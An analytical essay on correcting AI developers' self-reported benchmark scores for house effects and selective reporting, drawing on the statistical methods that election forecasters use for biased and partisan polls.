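# Correcting AI benchmark results for developer house effects and selective reporting

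## How AI benchmark scores and poll averages are produced

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A model's score is usually the share it gets right. Companies that build AI models test their own models and publish scores when they release them. They decide which tests to run, how to run them and which results to publish, and they have a commercial interest in how the scores look. This can cause two distortions. A *house effect* is one source's stable tendency to report results above or below what others find for the same thing. *Selective reporting* means publishing some results and withholding others depending on how they came out.

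Election forecasters also deal with house effects and selective reporting. Some polling firms' results lean towards one party year after year, and campaigns tend to release the private polls that flatter them. Poll aggregators have developed statistical corrections for both problems. Whether the same corrections would work on AI results depends partly on how benchmark scores and poll averages are produced.

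### From question set to launch post

GPQA Diamond is a convenient benchmark to follow because it is simple and is a standard science test for leading models. Its parent set, GPQA, has 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the test, people who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts got 34%, with free use of the web and more than half an hour on average. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Random guessing scores 25%, and GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark came out.

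OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, or about 190 of 198 questions correct. OpenAI made nearly all of the decisions involved in producing that score.

Developers choose which version of a model to test. OpenAI ran its evaluations in its research environment or through its API (the interface for programmers), and notes that the output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. Versions can also differ in their safeguards. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. For two benchmarks in its tables, OpenAI filled the Fable columns with Mythos scores and disclosed this in a footnote. Developers also choose which version of a rival's model to compare against. Chan pointed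 out in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4, using scores from a year earlier. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks they shared.

The next component is the *harness*, the software that gives a model its prompts and tools and collects its answers. For GPQA Diamond, it is little more than a prompt template and a few sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. Even so, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, looked at four public implementations and found four different templates and default temperatures from 0 to 1. These differences hardly affect scores on this test. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and temperature for one open model, the average score moved between 74% and 80%, no more than chance would produce on so short a test.

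Harnesses matter far more on agentic tests, where a model works through many steps with tools. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness moved GPT-5 by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a larger difference on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI built for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. Both scores are correct, and OpenAI's launch post gives the higher one with a footnote about the harness.

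*Reasoning effort*, the setting for how much a model works before it answers, can also change scores substantially. On the standard harness, ARC Prize measured 17.5% for Astra at low effort, against the 62.7% at maximum. OpenAI states that its evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort", so the 96.0% on GPQA Diamond is the best result from however many settings the company tried. More effort does not always give a higher score. On the other ARC harness, the score was 99.9% at the "high" setting and 98.6% at "max". Gaps that small may well be due to chance, and reporting the maximum includes any lucky gain in the published score.

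The number of attempts can matter as much. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% with up to four. Limits on the length of a run also affect scores. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on a test of writing software exploits with a cap of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. The method of marking the raw output matters too. For GPQA Diamond, a short program looks for the chosen letter, and a strict program marks any answer in the wrong format as incorrect. For this reason, one older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% in Epoch AI's runs, well below what guessing would earn.

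Last, the developer decides which results to publish. OpenAI included tests that Astra lost, such as Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where it scored 57.2% against 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. But the same tables contain internal benchmarks that outsiders cannot check, and many dashes in place of rivals' scores. Some dashes have an innocent explanation. OpenAI left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refused most of the questions. It gives no reason for most of the other dashes, and a test that a company drops altogether does not appear in the tables at all. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o, Chan found that it reported only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3, and wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four.

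### Where the scores appear

Launch posts are the most visible source of *developer-reported scores*, which are results from the company that built the model. These companies also publish system cards, which are longer documents about a model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for instance, has chapters on biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities.

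Benchmark owners keep leaderboards of their own. ARC Prize now lists results from both of its harnesses, each with a label.

A third group consists of organisations that test other companies' models and publish *independent scores*. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and publishes its settings and the transcripts of those runs. The evaluation company Artificial Analysis aims to test every model under identical conditions and generally counts only first attempts, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. It combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. The index no longer includes GPQA Diamond, though the company still runs that test on new models.

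Independent scores can be published as early as the developer's own. Artificial Analysis' article on GPT-6.2 Astra, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), has the same date as the system card, 17 November. It puts the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 57 on the index, while OpenAI's September post quotes 61.2, because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index. A fair comparison therefore needs a *matched pair*, meaning a developer-reported score and an independent score for the same model on the same version of a benchmark.

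Even a matched pair can differ because of *setup effects*, changes in score that come from how someone runs the test. Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the Claude 3.5 Sonnet of October 2024, where Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points. Epoch AI blamed the settings but could not say which, because evaluators often do not report them. (Its later view is that developers' scores on this particular test match independent runs.)

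Outsiders also cannot always test a model properly. Epoch AI accessed open models through various hosting companies and ran into rate limits, cut-off answers and other faults, more often with newer models. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes how several independent testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's safeguards made it refuse some test prompts or pass them to a weaker model. An independent score can therefore be too low for reasons unrelated to the developer's honesty.

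In practice the sources get mixed. Epoch AI's capability index draws on 59 benchmarks: 13 that Epoch AI runs itself, 32 from outside leaderboards and 14 with developer-reported scores, most of them older tests.

### Bias, variance and sampling error

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 85%, in the sense that it would get 85% right over an endless supply of questions like those in GPQA Diamond. The test has only 198. Some sets of 198 would happen to suit the model and others would not, so the score will land somewhat above or below 85%. That miss is *sampling error*. *Variance* measures how widely such scores scatter around their average, and its square root is the *standard error*. For questions that are simply right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula, with *p* for accuracy and *n* for the number of questions:

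standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.85 × 0.15/198) ≈ 0.025

The standard error is about 2.5 percentage points. Roughly 95% of the time, the score will fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, or between 80% and 90% here.

*Bias* is error that does not average out. Suppose the developer's choice of harness and effort raises the same model's score by 3 points over a standard setup, so that its scores scatter around 88% instead of 85%. A test ten times as long would bring the standard error below 1 point but would not remove the 3-point difference. A house effect is a bias of this sort, measured relative to other sources.

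Miller separates the scatter into two parts. One comes from which questions were drawn, and the other from randomness in the answers, since a model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. Repeated runs shrink only the second part. In Miller's worked example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, endless repeats would remove two thirds of the variance, and only more questions could reduce the rest. In a matched pair, the developer and the independent evaluator use the same 198 questions, so the effect of the draw largely cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

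Comparisons between models are less reliable than launch posts make them look. In OpenAI's table, Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 95.3% on GPQA Diamond, 0.7 points behind Astra. That gap is one or two questions, and it is smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.4 points at a score of 96%. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, points out that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models. The simple formula for the standard error can also give a figure that is too low. Where questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, Miller found true standard errors up to three times as large.

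### How a poll enters an average

Silver Bulletin, forecaster Nate Silver's site, publishes averages of US polls and explains how it makes them. For example, a firm working for the Democrats might survey likely voters on the "generic ballot", which asks which party they will support for Congress, and find the Democrats 6 points ahead.

Silver Bulletin accepts nearly all professional surveys, including campaigns' internal polls. It excludes firms that it suspects of faking data, polls by hobbyists, and polls that give respondents leading information before asking their questions. When a firm publishes several results from the same survey under different turnout assumptions, Silver Bulletin averages them. By contrast, OpenAI reports a model's highest score across effort settings, and Epoch AI does the same when it builds its index, to capture the upper end of what each model can do.

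The average then gives more weight to polls that have large samples and recent fieldwork and come from firms with a record of accuracy and openness. Sample size matters less than the textbook formula implies, which Silver Bulletin tentatively attributes to the complicated ways pollsters weight their respondents. A firm that polls every day cannot dominate the average, because its surveys share a capped total weight.

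The adjustment for house effects compares the firm's polls with others from the same period and removes part of the difference. The more polls the firm has done, the larger the share removed. Our imaginary firm has no record yet, but it has a partisan sponsor. Silver Bulletin assumes that a partisan poll on this question favours its own side by about 1.7 points, so it counts the 6-point lead as roughly 4.3 points until it has more evidence about the firm. It also excludes partisan polls when setting the neutral baseline.

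Finally, Silver Bulletin fits a smooth curve through the adjusted polls over time. It then measures each firm's lean again from the new curve, and repeats both steps until the results barely change. It tunes the curve to predict the next polls rather than the vote itself.

### The proposed correspondence

| Polling | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Pollster | Developer |
| Race | Model |
| Turnout assumptions | Harness, reasoning effort, number of attempts |
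| Internal campaign poll | Launch post |
| Polling average | Capability index built from many benchmarks |
| Election result | Nothing equivalent |

Pollsters measure a common race, so a firm that leans one way stands out against the others. Developers mostly measure their own candidate.

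## How forecasters estimate and remove a pollster's lean

To remove a house effect, a forecaster has to measure each firm's lean, decide how much of that measurement to believe, and choose what counts as having no lean. Forecasters cannot make that last choice from polls alone, so every method relies on an outside assumption for it.

Forecasters usually express a pollster's lean in points on the lead, which is one candidate's share minus the other's. Moving 1 point of vote share from one candidate to the other changes the lead by 2 points.

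### Comparing each firm with the trendline

A made-up race with two pollsters shows why Silver Bulletin repeats its cycle of fitting a curve and measuring each firm's lean from it. Suppose opinion stays still for two months. Firm A finds the Democrats 4 points ahead in every poll, and firm B finds them 1 point ahead. A publishes three polls in September and one in October, while B publishes one in September and three in October. The Democrats' lead in the plain average falls from 3.25 points in September to 1.75 in October, a drop of 1.5 points caused entirely by the change in how many polls each firm published.

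Compared with those averages, A's polls are about 1.1 points too favourable to the Democrats and B's about 1.1 points too unfavourable. Both figures are too small, because each firm pulled the average towards its own results in the month when it polled most. Subtracting them and averaging again still cuts the false drop to 0.4 points. Repeating the process gives leans of 1.4 points and a drop of 0.1. After a few more rounds, the leans reach 1.5 points each way and the drop disappears.

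Silver Bulletin's *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?* appeared 39 days before the 2024 presidential election and lists the leans this procedure gave for firms with at least five polls of the race. Measured in points of Kamala Harris's lead, the leans were −2.6 for Rasmussen Reports, −2.7 for Trafalgar Group, +1.9 for Ipsos and +1.2 for Morning Consult. A Rasmussen poll with Donald Trump 1 point ahead therefore counted as a Harris lead of between 1 and 2 points. The adjustment barely changed the same result from the *New York Times* and Siena College, whose lean was −0.06.

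That figure is near zero partly because of how it is calculated. Highly rated nonpartisan firms act as the "center of gravity" in the calculation, so the curve tends to run close to their polls. A top-rated firm's small house effect is therefore weak evidence that the firm is unbiased.

The adjustment also treats each candidate's share separately, because some firms record more undecided voters than others. YouGov's polls ran 0.6 points low for Harris and 0.5 points low for Trump. Those errors nearly cancel in the lead, so a method that adjusted only the lead would have missed them.

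### How much of a measured lean to believe

A firm with no lean can still, by chance, produce a few polls in a row that favour one side. Forecasters therefore use *shrinkage*, which means moving a firm's estimated lean towards a prior value, and moving it further when they have less data. For a nonpartisan pollster the prior value is normally zero. Silver Bulletin bases the amount of shrinkage on the total number of people a firm has surveyed, and subtracts nearly all of the measured lean from the results of firms that poll constantly.

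FiftyPlusOne, a site that publishes poll averages and forecasts for US elections, gives exact formulas for its 2026 congressional model. It first builds an average for each race from the polls of the previous 90 days. Then it measures how far a firm's polls sit from those averages across every race the firm has covered in the current election cycle. For a firm with *n* polls, it keeps this much:

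retained lean = *n*/(*n* + 5) × measured lean

A firm that leans 3 points over five polls has a retained lean of 5/10 × 3 = 1.5 points. With one poll it would be 0.5 points, and with 50 polls about 2.7.

The next step adjusts for a firm whose lean in one race differs from its overall lean. FiftyPlusOne takes the difference between the two and adds *n*/(*n* + 20) of it to the correction, where *n* now counts only the firm's polls in that race. Say two of the firm's five polls were in one Senate race and leaned 5 points, 2 more than its overall lean. The model adds 2/22 × 2, or about 0.2 points, which brings the total correction for the firm's polls in that race to 1.7 points. FiftyPlusOne uses a constant as large as 20 because it regards a lean as mostly a property of the firm.

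The standard justification for formulas of this shape assumes that firms' true leans vary around zero with variance τ², and that single polls vary around their firm's usual result with variance σ². The estimate with the smallest expected squared error then keeps *n*/(*n* + σ²/τ²) of the lean measured from *n* polls. For a poll of 1,000 people in a close race, sampling error on the lead has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. A constant (σ²/τ²) of 5 would therefore be right if true leans had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, which roughly matches Silver Bulletin's 2024 list. A constant of 20 would be right if race-specific leans had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points.

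FiftyPlusOne also includes the firm's lean in earlier cycles, with each cycle counting half as much as the one after it. These earlier cycles get at most about a fifth of the weight in House races and a tenth in Senate races. If the firm in the example had shown no lean in the past, its 1.5 points would fall to about 1.2 in a House race. The weight is best kept low because a firm's lean can change between cycles. Morning Consult leaned towards Harris in Silver Bulletin's 2024 list, but by June 2026 G. Elliott Morris, who produces FiftyPlusOne's averages, was listing it among the firms whose numbers are typically low for Democrats.

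Strength In Numbers' *Beware phantom poll swings (and how to spot them)* explains why the Democrats' lead on the generic ballot fell from 6.7 to about 5.5 points in two weeks. Morris thought some of the fall was real, but that much of it came from a run of polls by right-leaning firms, while a strong *New York Times*/Siena result for the Democrats was already a month old. His average already corrects for house effects, but shrinkage leaves part of each lean in place, so a change in which firms are polling can still move the average.

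### One statistical model for all the polls

Academic forecasters usually estimate the leans and the trend together. Jackman, in *Pooling the Polls Over an Election Campaign* (2005), set out a compact version for the 2004 Australian election, using 66 polls from five organisations. House effects were plain to see in those polls: differences between organisations accounted for 41% of the variation in their estimates. The model has two lines:

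yᵢ ~ Normal(αₜ + δⱼ, σᵢ²)

αₜ ~ Normal(αₜ₋₁, ω²)

Here yᵢ is the governing Coalition's share in poll *i*, αₜ is its true support on day *t*, and δⱼ is the lean of organisation *j*. The poll's standard error, σᵢ, is calculated from its sample size. The second line sets support on each day equal to the previous day's plus a small random step. The model also estimates ω, the typical size of that step. This lets the model use polls from nearby days to estimate support on any given day, including days without polls.

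*Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting of Presidential Elections in the States* (Linzer, 2013) extended the approach to all 50 US states, so that estimates for a state with few polls could draw on polls from other states. Linzer replaced the normal distribution with a binomial one, which describes the number of respondents who choose a candidate. He left out house effects because he argued that they usually cancel when many firms poll at once, and that most firms publish too few polls for separate estimates to be practical. @pakremp (2016) put a house term back in a version of Linzer's model for the 2016 election.

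*The Economist*'s model belongs to the same family. Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris (2020), in *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election*, described its first version, and the 2024 team started from the same code, according to *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024). Han, Gelman and Vehtari (2026), in *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling*, write the model out in full. For a state poll, with the terms given names instead of Greek letters, it is:

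yᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, πᵢ)

logit(πᵢ) = opinion + state error + house + mode + population + noise

Of the nᵢ respondents in poll *i* who back one of the two main candidates, yᵢ choose the Democrat, and πᵢ is the probability that any one of them does. The logit, log(π/(1 − π)), keeps that probability between 0 and 1. Near an even race, adding 0.04 on this scale raises the Democrat's share by about 1 point. The terms on the right mean the following:

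- *Opinion* is true support in that state on that day. It moves in small random steps, and similar states tend to move together.
- *State error* is a miss common to all polls of the state.
- *House* is the firm's lean, the same in all its polls.
- *Mode* is the effect of the interview method, such as live phone calls or online forms.
- *Population* is the effect of whom the firm surveyed, such as all adults or likely voters.
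- *Noise* is whatever else is peculiar to the single poll.

For a national poll, the model replaces the opinion and state-error terms with a weighted sum over all states.

House effects have a normal prior centred on zero. Like FiftyPlusOne's formula, this prior keeps a firm's estimated lean near zero if it has only two polls, but lets its polls largely determine the estimate if it has fifty. Fitting everything at once also lets the forecast reflect the uncertainty about each lean, whereas the trendline method subtracts one fixed number.

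Separate terms for mode and population keep the model from attributing to one firm a bias it shares with others. If all online polls run 1 point high, the mode term can account for that point, and the house term covers only what is left. How well the model separates these effects depends on how varied the data are. In Jackman's polls, one organisation used the internet, one used face-to-face interviews and three used the telephone. The internet and face-to-face polls had the largest leans, but Jackman could not tell whether this was due to the interview method or to how those two organisations found and weighted their respondents.

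### What fixes the zero

In the made-up race, firms A and B differ by 3 points. More polls from them can't determine how to divide those 3 points between their leans, because adding any number to both leans and subtracting it from the Democrats' lead leaves the predicted result of every poll unchanged. The trendline loop settled on leans of +1.5 and −1.5 only because it started from zero and the two firms had equal weight. If it had started with leans of 0 and −3, it would have stopped there immediately, with the Democrats 4 points ahead.

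Something from outside has to fix the zero. The answer depends heavily on what the forecaster chooses:

| What fixes the zero | A's lean | B's lean | Democrats' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leans must sum to zero | +1.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| The forecaster trusts firm A | 0 | −3 | 4 |
| The Democrats go on to lose by 1 point | +5 | +2 | −1 |

The last row is based on the assumption that opinion did not change before the vote. If that is right, both firms leaned towards the Democrats, and comparing them with each other could not have revealed this.

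Cademartori (2023), in *Identifiability and Falsifiability*, calculates how much information a measurement loses when its bias is unknown. Suppose a level could plausibly vary with variance *V*, and a single measurement of it has a noise variance of 1 and an unknown bias with variance *B*. The measurement then carries ½ log(1 + *V*/(1 + *B*)) of information about the level. When *V* is 9, this is about 1.7 bits with no bias, 0.5 bits with *B* at 9, and 0.06 bits with *B* at 100, so a forecaster who accepts that a lone source could have a bias of any size learns almost nothing from it.

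Jackman anchored his model to the election result by forcing its estimate for polling day to equal the Coalition's actual 52.74% of the two-party vote. He noted that "the model unravels" without such an anchor. The result also made it possible to test other anchors. Before the election he had assumed that the polls were right on average, but they understated the Coalition's vote share by an average of 2.8 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3). The online poll was low by 5.7 points and the face-to-face pollster, Roy Morgan, by 4.9. The three telephone pollsters were low by 1.3 points on average, so trusting only them would have been better, but a forecaster would have needed a reason to pick them beforehand.

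Silver Bulletin trusts some firms largely because they were accurate in past elections. *The Economist*'s model relies on priors that each house effect is near zero and that the vote will be close to a forecast based on economic and political conditions. That forecast also constrains the overall level of the model's estimates. Even so, Han and colleagues point out that forecasters cannot identify an error common to the whole industry from one campaign's polls.

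### Polls paid for by one side

A lean of zero is a reasonable starting guess for nonpartisan pollsters, but not for polls commissioned by a campaign or party group, which forecasters treat differently from the start. Whoever paid for such a poll has a stake in the result and some say in whether it is published, as an AI developer does with the results in its launch post.

Silver Bulletin treats polls with partisan sponsors as "guilty until proven innocent". In 2024 it assumed that such polls of the presidential race exaggerated the lead of the sponsor's candidate by about 3 points. Its 2026 midterm model assumes an average of about 4 points for congressional and governors' races. Both figures are well above the 1.7 points it assumes for generic-ballot polls, perhaps because a campaign has more to gain from a favorable poll of its own race.

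Evidence can override the prior only gradually. If a sponsor's presidential polls have matched the average exactly, and there are enough of them to count as much as the prior, the model would still subtract 1.5 points.

FiftyPlusOne found that partisan House and Senate polls released since 1998 overstate support for their side by about 2 points. It shifts these polls back by that amount and cuts their weight by about half. If FiftyPlusOne means 2 points of vote share, its figure may be closer to Silver Bulletin's 4 than it looks, because moving 2 points from one party to the other changes the lead by 4.

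A partisan poll remains less reliable than a neutral one even after the shift, because some sponsors exaggerate by much more than the average and others hardly at all. Halving the poll's weight accounts for this. Suppose three neutral polls each have a Democrat 2 points ahead, and her campaign's own poll has her 6 ahead. A plain average gives her a 3-point lead. Taking 2 points off her lead in the campaign's poll and halving that poll's weight gives 2.3.

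The 2024 version of *The Economist*'s model estimates how much polls with partisan sponsors exaggerate. It adds a term, η, to polls with a Democratic sponsor, subtracts the same η from polls with a Republican sponsor, and leaves other polls alone. The prior for η is an exponential distribution, which rules out negative values and favours small ones. The modellers therefore fix the direction of the lean in advance and use current polls to help estimate its size. Using a single η assumes that both parties' sponsors exaggerate equally. If one party's sponsors exaggerated more, the model would correct their polls too little and the other party's too much.

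All of these figures cover only published polls, so they combine any slant in how sponsors run their polls with the effect of keeping disappointing ones private. A forecaster who only wants a better average does not need to separate the two. The distinction matters for judging a particular sponsor, because one that publishes everything would get the same initial penalty as one that publishes only its best results.

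Identifying the sponsor can also be difficult. Silver Bulletin normally applies the penalty according to who paid for the poll, since many firms work for both campaigns and neutral clients. The exceptions are Trafalgar and, in its current averages, Rasmussen, whose polls it may treat as partisan by default because both firms have worked with Republican campaigns without fully disclosing it. When a firm has both kinds of client, a forecaster can compare its polls with and without a partisan sponsor, but an AI company testing its own model is always the sponsor.

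### Effect on forecast accuracy

There is good evidence that house effects exist, but less evidence that removing them makes election forecasts more accurate. Linzer's model left out house effects and other survey errors, and he found that this made its 2008 forecasts only minimally overconfident. FiftyPlusOne says its model correctly favoured the Democrats to win the Senate in 2022 mainly because it measures pollsters' leans across races. That evidence covers only one election and comes from the model's own author.

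In a broader test, *How time and pollster history affect U.S. election forecasts*, Branstetter, Chian and colleagues (2024) produced monthly forecasts for past elections with and without a correction for each pollster's history. The correction was the pollster's average error against actual results in earlier elections, going back to 2004. To identify the pollsters, the researchers had to reduce over 1,500 different names in the data to 481 organisations.

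For the 2020 presidential election, the correction cut the average error on the lead in swing states by about 1.8 points. It helped in nearly every swing state but added more than 4 points to the error in Nevada in the late forecasts. It made little difference in the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections. In Senate races from 2012 to 2022, it helped in every election except 2014, when it made the forecasts almost 2 points worse. The Senate gains were strong in 2018, 2020 and 2022. The correction did not improve forecasts of races for governor.

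The correction probably failed in 2014 because the polls' lean changed direction. State polls had leaned Republican in 2008 and 2012, so the correction moved the 2014 polls towards the Democrats on average. But the polls began to lean Democratic that year, and the correction made their error larger. In later elections, there were more past results from which to estimate the lean, and the polls kept leaning Democratic. By 2022 the average correction was 1.8 points towards the Republicans.

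This pattern suggests that much of the gain came from correcting an error shared by pollsters, which a comparison between firms would not have found. The study therefore gives only indirect support to the methods of Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne, which measure firms mainly against one another. It also used no shrinkage, so even for a firm with two past polls, it removed the whole average error, including the part due to chance. Branstetter and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest separating bias from sampling error in future work. They also cite research on German elections in which pollsters seemed to overcorrect after each miss, so that their errors alternated in direction. Where that happens, subtracting the last election's error would make the next forecast worse.

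## How far developers' scores differ from independent ones

The developer's score minus the independent score in a matched pair is the closest equivalent, for an AI developer, of a pollster's measured lean. Three projects have compared scores from different sources, and their results look contradictory. One found no significant gap for any of eight models. Another found that developers' scores run 5 points high on average. The third found that about half of the scores it could compare differed by more than 5 points, in either direction.

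### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI chose the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and set its own GPQA Diamond score beside the published one:

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
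| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Epoch AI tested each gap separately and found none statistically significant. The smallest p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if chance were the only cause, was 0.32. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

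These eight separate tests can detect only large distortions. With a standard error of 2.7 points, a gap has to reach 1.96 × 2.7 = 5.3 points to be significant. If a developer had inflated such a score by 3 points, the test would have detected it about one time in five. Even if all the developers except Mistral had inflated their scores by 3 points, the chance that none of their seven tests came out significant would have been nearly one in five.

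Pooling the gaps gives a sharper answer. Mistral has to come out first, because it published no GPQA Diamond score for this model and Epoch AI used another evaluator's result that the company had endorsed. For the other seven:

mean gap = (1.2 + 1.7 − 0.2 + 2.8 + 0.5 + 1.6 + 0.4)/7 ≈ 1.1

standard error = √(2.2² + 3.2² + 3.2² + 2.8² + 2.0² + 2.6² + 2.7²)/7 ≈ 1.0

The 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to +3.1 points, so these data fit both perfect honesty and a lean of 3 points.

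The standard error of 1.0 is probably too large. Epoch AI averages many runs per model, so most of its error comes from the choice of questions, and that error cancels when two scores on the same questions are compared. However, Epoch AI's method understates the standard error by treating the developer's noisy score as exact. A systematic difference of about 1 point could well be real.

Llama 4 Maverick has the largest gap in the table. In 2025, Meta denied that it had boosted Llama 4's results by testing an internal version of the model. Its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*. It isn't clear that any such boost affected GPQA Diamond, but if it added a few points there, Epoch AI's test would probably have missed it.

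GPQA Diamond is also an easy case because it needs almost no harness. The table includes only one model per developer, so it leaves out the 10-point gap that Epoch AI once found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### 194 matched pairs on 15 benchmarks

*Close, But How Close?* (2026) is a much broader comparison, which Sam Donahue carried out as a fellow of the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). Across 194 matched pairs on 15 benchmarks, developers' scores averaged 5.0 points higher than independent ones, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 6.6.

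The data came from three collections, described in SPAR's *How We Built This*. Artificial Analysis supplied 5,031 independent scores. LLM Stats, a site that gathers scores from developers' papers and announcements, supplied 2,315. Epoch AI's database added 353, about half of them developer-reported. A language model then matched names that referred to the same model or benchmark, and repeated the doubtful cases three times. Most scores dropped out because only one source had measured that model on that benchmark.

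The project grades a pair Gold if the model, benchmark and method all match, Silver if there is some doubt about one of these, and Bronze if the methods are explicitly different. It discards a pair only if the model or benchmark differs. According to one caption on the site, verified pairs have passed the method check, which would exclude Bronze pairs, but the site doesn't include the number of pairs in each grade or an average for Gold pairs alone. The 5-point difference may therefore include cases where the developer gave its model tools and the independent tester did not.

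The site's own example adds to the doubt about the mean. The developer of MiMo-V2-Flash reported 83.7% on GPQA Diamond, and Artificial Analysis measured 83.5%. The site calls this 0.2-point gap "typical of the overall mean", which cannot be right if the mean is 5.0. The caption may just be careless, but most gaps could be small even if the mean is large. For example, if three quarters of the pairs agreed exactly and the rest differed by 20 points, the mean would be 5.

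The interval is wide enough to make something like this plausible. If the 194 gaps were independent, it would imply that single gaps have a standard deviation of about 11 points, while chance would produce less than 4 on a test the size of GPQA Diamond. The site also describes the distribution as skewed towards over-reporting, so it would be useful to report the median gap too. The interval may be too narrow, because the same models and developers recur across the pairs and their gaps are probably related.

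The project audited its method and found 27 problems, including a bias towards reasoning versions of models. If a developer's score for a reasoning version were compared with an independent score for the ordinary version, the difference would look like over-reporting.

SPAR found no significant difference in bias between American and Chinese developers. The main page gives a p-value of 0.29, while *About This Project* (Donahue, 2026) gives 0.13. Neither figure shows that the two groups are equally biased, and a comparison between countries could easily miss a large bias at one company.

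Donahue also estimates that the US lead in AI capability is between 1.4% and 6.8%, depending on the index, and says the lowest figure comes from filtering out inflated self-reported scores. I would expect this filtering to narrow the lead only slightly if developers in both countries inflate their scores equally. The 6.8% figure also comes from Artificial Analysis' index, which already relies on independent tests.

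### Disagreement across the public record

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compiled 101,955 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. The results covered 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% of which had results from only one party. Only 180 pairs, about 0.4%, had scores from both the developer and an outside party.

*The novelty exposed* (2026), a review of 40 technical reports by developers of open-weight models, found that only eight included any evaluation by a third party. In 22 of the 40, the developers had copied some or all of the scores for rival models from other reports. Two published scores can therefore come from a single measurement, in which case their agreement is not evidence that the score is accurate.

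Reuel and colleagues compared the highest and lowest scores wherever several organisations had scored the same model on the same metric. The gap exceeded 5% of the metric's range (5 points on a test scored from 0 to 100) in 94 of 181 such cases, or 51.9%. The paper also reports a divergence that large in 7.2% of all multi-party combinations, of which there were about 900. The 51.9% figure is the fairer summary if most of those combinations had no scores on a common metric, but 7.2% is fairer if most of them had scores that agreed.

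The results for MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, suggest that scores from different organisations often agree. Two or more organisations had reported scores for 166 models, and only six entries differed by more than the threshold.

These figures don't measure whether developers' scores tend to be higher or lower than independent ones, because they don't include which source reported the higher score. For GPT-5 on the mathematics test MATH-500, the scores ranged from 84.7% on LLM Stats to 98.9% from Artificial Analysis. LLM Stats collects developers' scores, so the independent score appears to be higher here, unless the two sites used different versions of the test. Two outside organisations can also disagree. Hugging Face's score for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro was 20.9% and Arcadia Impact's was 61.8%, though they may have tested different sizes of the model.

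Mislabelling of this sort could account for a good part of the 51.9%. When Reuel and colleagues checked samples of their automatic matching, it was right for 98.3% of model names but only 77.4% of benchmark names. Random variation between runs also contributes. If a model scores about 75% on GPQA Diamond and half of the variance comes from randomness in its answers, two single runs with identical settings would differ by more than 5 points about one time in ten. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that a single-run score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen.

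### What a gap consists of

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between Epoch AI's average of 1.1 points and SPAR's 5.0. The choice of benchmarks and the looseness of the matching are better candidates. A matched pair shows only the total of several things:

developer's score − independent score = setup difference + favourable selection + independent tester's shortfall + chance

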